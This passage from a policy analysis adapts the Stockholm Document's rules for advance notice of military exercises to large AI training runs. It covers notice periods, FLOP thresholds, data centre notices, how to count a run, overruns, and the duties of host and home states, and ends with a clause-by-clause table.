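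A rolling calendar would suit AI better. Governments would update the list every quarter, as in the American proposal, and give only the quarter in which each run is expected to begin. A run above the upper level would have to be on the list for 90 days before it started. Ninety days before a run, the developer has usually settled the infrastructure and is working on the architecture. A late decision would delay the run by at most 90 days, whatever the time of year, and other governments would still get more than twice the notice required by the 42-day rule.

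One project has already published much of what a notice would contain. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced on 2 September that the run had begun and that pre-training would end on 1 December. It gave the model's size and the amount of data, and the public could follow the run live. The developers had also published a prediction of the finished model's score on a standard test. With 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, the run needed about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a fortieth of the notice level. However, a project that works in the open does not need to hide its plans from rivals, and even this announcement came after training had started.

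### Long notice for data centres

The longest Stockholm notice, 13.5 to 25.5 months, comes too early for a training run. For the larger of the two runs in 2029, the deadline fell 21.5 months before the start, more than nine months before a developer would normally begin planning. At fourfold growth a year, the largest runs become twelve times larger in 21.5 months, so any figure in the notice would be close to meaningless.

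It fits the construction of large data centres much better. Epoch AI's dashboard puts the time needed to build a one-gigawatt site at 2.1 years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites that Epoch tracks. If a government announced a gigawatt site when construction began, the notice period would normally end before the site was finished, so nobody would have to wait.

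Some projects are much faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* records that the first Colossus site took 122 days to build. The site needed about 300 megawatts, so a rule with a one-gigawatt threshold would not have covered it. Even if the rule had, the builders would have finished more than nine months before the shortest Stockholm period ended. The dates of slow projects are also uncertain. The same article expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch's November 2026 figures put it at 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

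Outsiders can check a threshold set in gigawatts. Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images, permits and company statements. A gigawatt also supports more computation each year as chips improve, so the rule would not become lax the way the Vienna thresholds did when armies shrank.

Epoch's study of construction times covers large American campuses, where permits are public. Chinese officials can already learn a good deal about American sites, while American officials can learn less about Chinese ones. Washington would therefore gain more from the exchange than Beijing, and Beijing might ask for something in return.

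The early notice also gives little information about how a site will be used, and a finished site can be used for many runs. The notice could replace the two-year notice for runs only if the 90-day and 42-day rules stayed in place.

### What counts as one run

There are at least three ways to define a run. The narrowest counts each continuous computation as one run. This is easy to check in a log, but a developer can get around it by stopping the computation and starting a new one. Another definition counts all the computation that goes into one model, as the European guidelines do. The broadest would add up all of a developer's training in a given period, whatever models it was for.

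Counting runs together, rather than singly or by model, already makes a large difference. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 in a month. At Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, those runs would total over 4 × 10^26 FLOP. None of them would need a notice if counted singly or by model, but together they would exceed the original calendar level. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

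The best compromise for advance notice is to count computation by model, adding together all stages of training as the European guidelines do. A developer that never stops training a model would send a new notice for each further 10^26 FLOP, or about three a year if it used a quarter of the example cluster. This rule would not cover the many smaller runs in Lee's example. Those belong in a compute allocation report, or under a second trigger for total research computation, which would work like the 300-tank threshold at Stockholm.

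### Runs and crossings that nobody planned

The Stockholm exception for exercises without warning has no obvious counterpart, since a training run doesn't depend on surprise. A government might still want an exception for emergencies, such as training a defensive model quickly after a cyberattack. Refusing would be safest. If the participants insisted, they could allow each state one such run a year, of up to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, with notice on the day it starts. The example cluster finishes a run of that size in 38 days, which is shorter than the ordinary notice period of 42 days. A larger exception would defeat the purpose of the schedule, just as Russia's 2014 readiness test of 150,000 troops defeated the purpose of giving notice of military exercises.

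Unexpected crossings are more common. Suppose a model has taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and its reinforcement learning goes so well that the developer wants to continue past 10^26. Making the developer stop for 42 days would penalize it for something it didn't foresee. But if developers could continue without limit, they would all plan for 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then claim that the overrun was unexpected.

A middle course is to require notice as soon as the developer expects a run to cross 10^26 FLOP, and to let the run continue up to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP during the 42-day notice period. On a quarter of the example cluster, the extra 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes 35 days, so a developer that gave notice a week before the crossing would not have to stop.

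Some runs fail and have to begin again. During a new 42-day wait, the example cluster would lose 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training, almost half of the 90-day run. The developer should be free to restart at once if it reports the restart and the new attempt stays within the announced dates and total.

### When a run outgrows its notice

A training run can grow larger than forecast, as the American military exercise Certain Challenge did. Epoch AI believes that a developer can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort.

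A ceiling in the notice would deal with this. The developer would state the most computation it intends to use, and could not exceed that figure by more than 20% until 42 days after giving a new notice. Suppose it announces a ceiling of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the 90-day run, which makes the limit 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and then decides to double the number of chips from day 45. The run would pass the limit on day 83, so the developer would have to give the new notice by day 41, four days before the extra chips arrive.

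The margin could be wider, such as the 30% that the European guidelines allow for errors in an estimate. Developers would then send fewer corrections, but any who wanted to hide the true size of a run could do so more easily. Whatever the margin, a run should not pass the calendar level unless it is on the list.

Smaller changes, such as a later start or a lower total, need only a short message. A cancelled run needs one too, because other governments will otherwise see busy chips at the announced site and assume that the run is under way.

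### Host state or home state

The Stockholm Document requires the host state to announce an exercise. For AI, the host state would be the country where the chips are. Its officials can enter the building, read the power meters and admit inspectors, but they may know nothing about the plans of a foreign company that rents the site.

The developer's home government can get the plans for a training run from the company, but it cannot let anyone into a data centre abroad. It is also the only government that can see the whole of a run spread over several countries. If a developer divides a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP equally among three countries, each hosts 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too little to require an announcement.

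The home state should therefore have a duty to announce the full run, and each host state should have a duty to confirm the chips and dates for its part. If their accounts disagreed, the other participants would have a reason to ask questions. The Stockholm text, in the OSCE's English copy, offers two precedents. It let a host hand over some of its duties towards observers to another state taking part in the exercise, as long as it said who would do what. It also entitled every state to "timely clarification" from any other about how that state was applying the rules.

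Requiring two notices for one run adds paperwork, and a host that earns money from renting out chips may not check its customers closely. The larger gap is that a company based outside the agreement could train in a country also outside it without anyone having to announce the run. Almost every country in Europe took part at Stockholm. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the leading developers, but both governments would have to apply it to their companies' data centres abroad.

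### The schedule clause by clause

The table brings together the choices made above. Paragraph numbers refer to the Stockholm Document.

| Stockholm clause | Counterpart for training runs | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Europe as far as the Urals (Annex I) | Data centres in participating states, and those their companies use abroad | Companies and data centres outside the agreement |
| Notice 42 days ahead (29) | The same, before any run above 10^26 FLOP | Some very capable models take less computation |
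| Host state gives notice (30) | Home state announces the run, and host states confirm their part | Hosts may not know what their customers are doing |
| 13,000 troops or 300 tanks (31) | 10^26 FLOP for one model, or a quarterly total for all research | The largest companies would exceed a quarterly total every time |
| Exercises without warning (32) | None, or one emergency run a year up to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Each government decides what an emergency is |
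| Contents of the notice (33–37) | Developer, earliest start, ceiling in FLOP and host states | All the figures come from the developer |
| Observers from 17,000 troops (38–54) | Foreign observers at runs above the upper level, from the first day | Companies have so far admitted only private evaluators |
| Annual calendar with a 14-day start window (55–58) | Quarterly list that names the quarter of the start | Developers can list runs they may never do |
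| Early information above 40,000 troops, and a condition above 75,000 (59–60) | Early notice of new sites of one gigawatt or more | Developers can combine smaller sites |
| Above 40,000 troops, in the calendar or not at all (61) | Above a level that quadruples yearly, on the list for 90 days or not at all | The level may rise faster than the runs do |
| Three inspections a year at 36 hours' notice (63–97) | The same, to count chips and check cables | Inspectors cannot establish what the chips computed |
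| Right to clarification (98) | Written answers when a notice and outside evidence disagree | An evasive answer has no consequences |
| Politically binding (101) | The same at first, with national laws that oblige companies to report | A government can repeal its law or ignore its promise |
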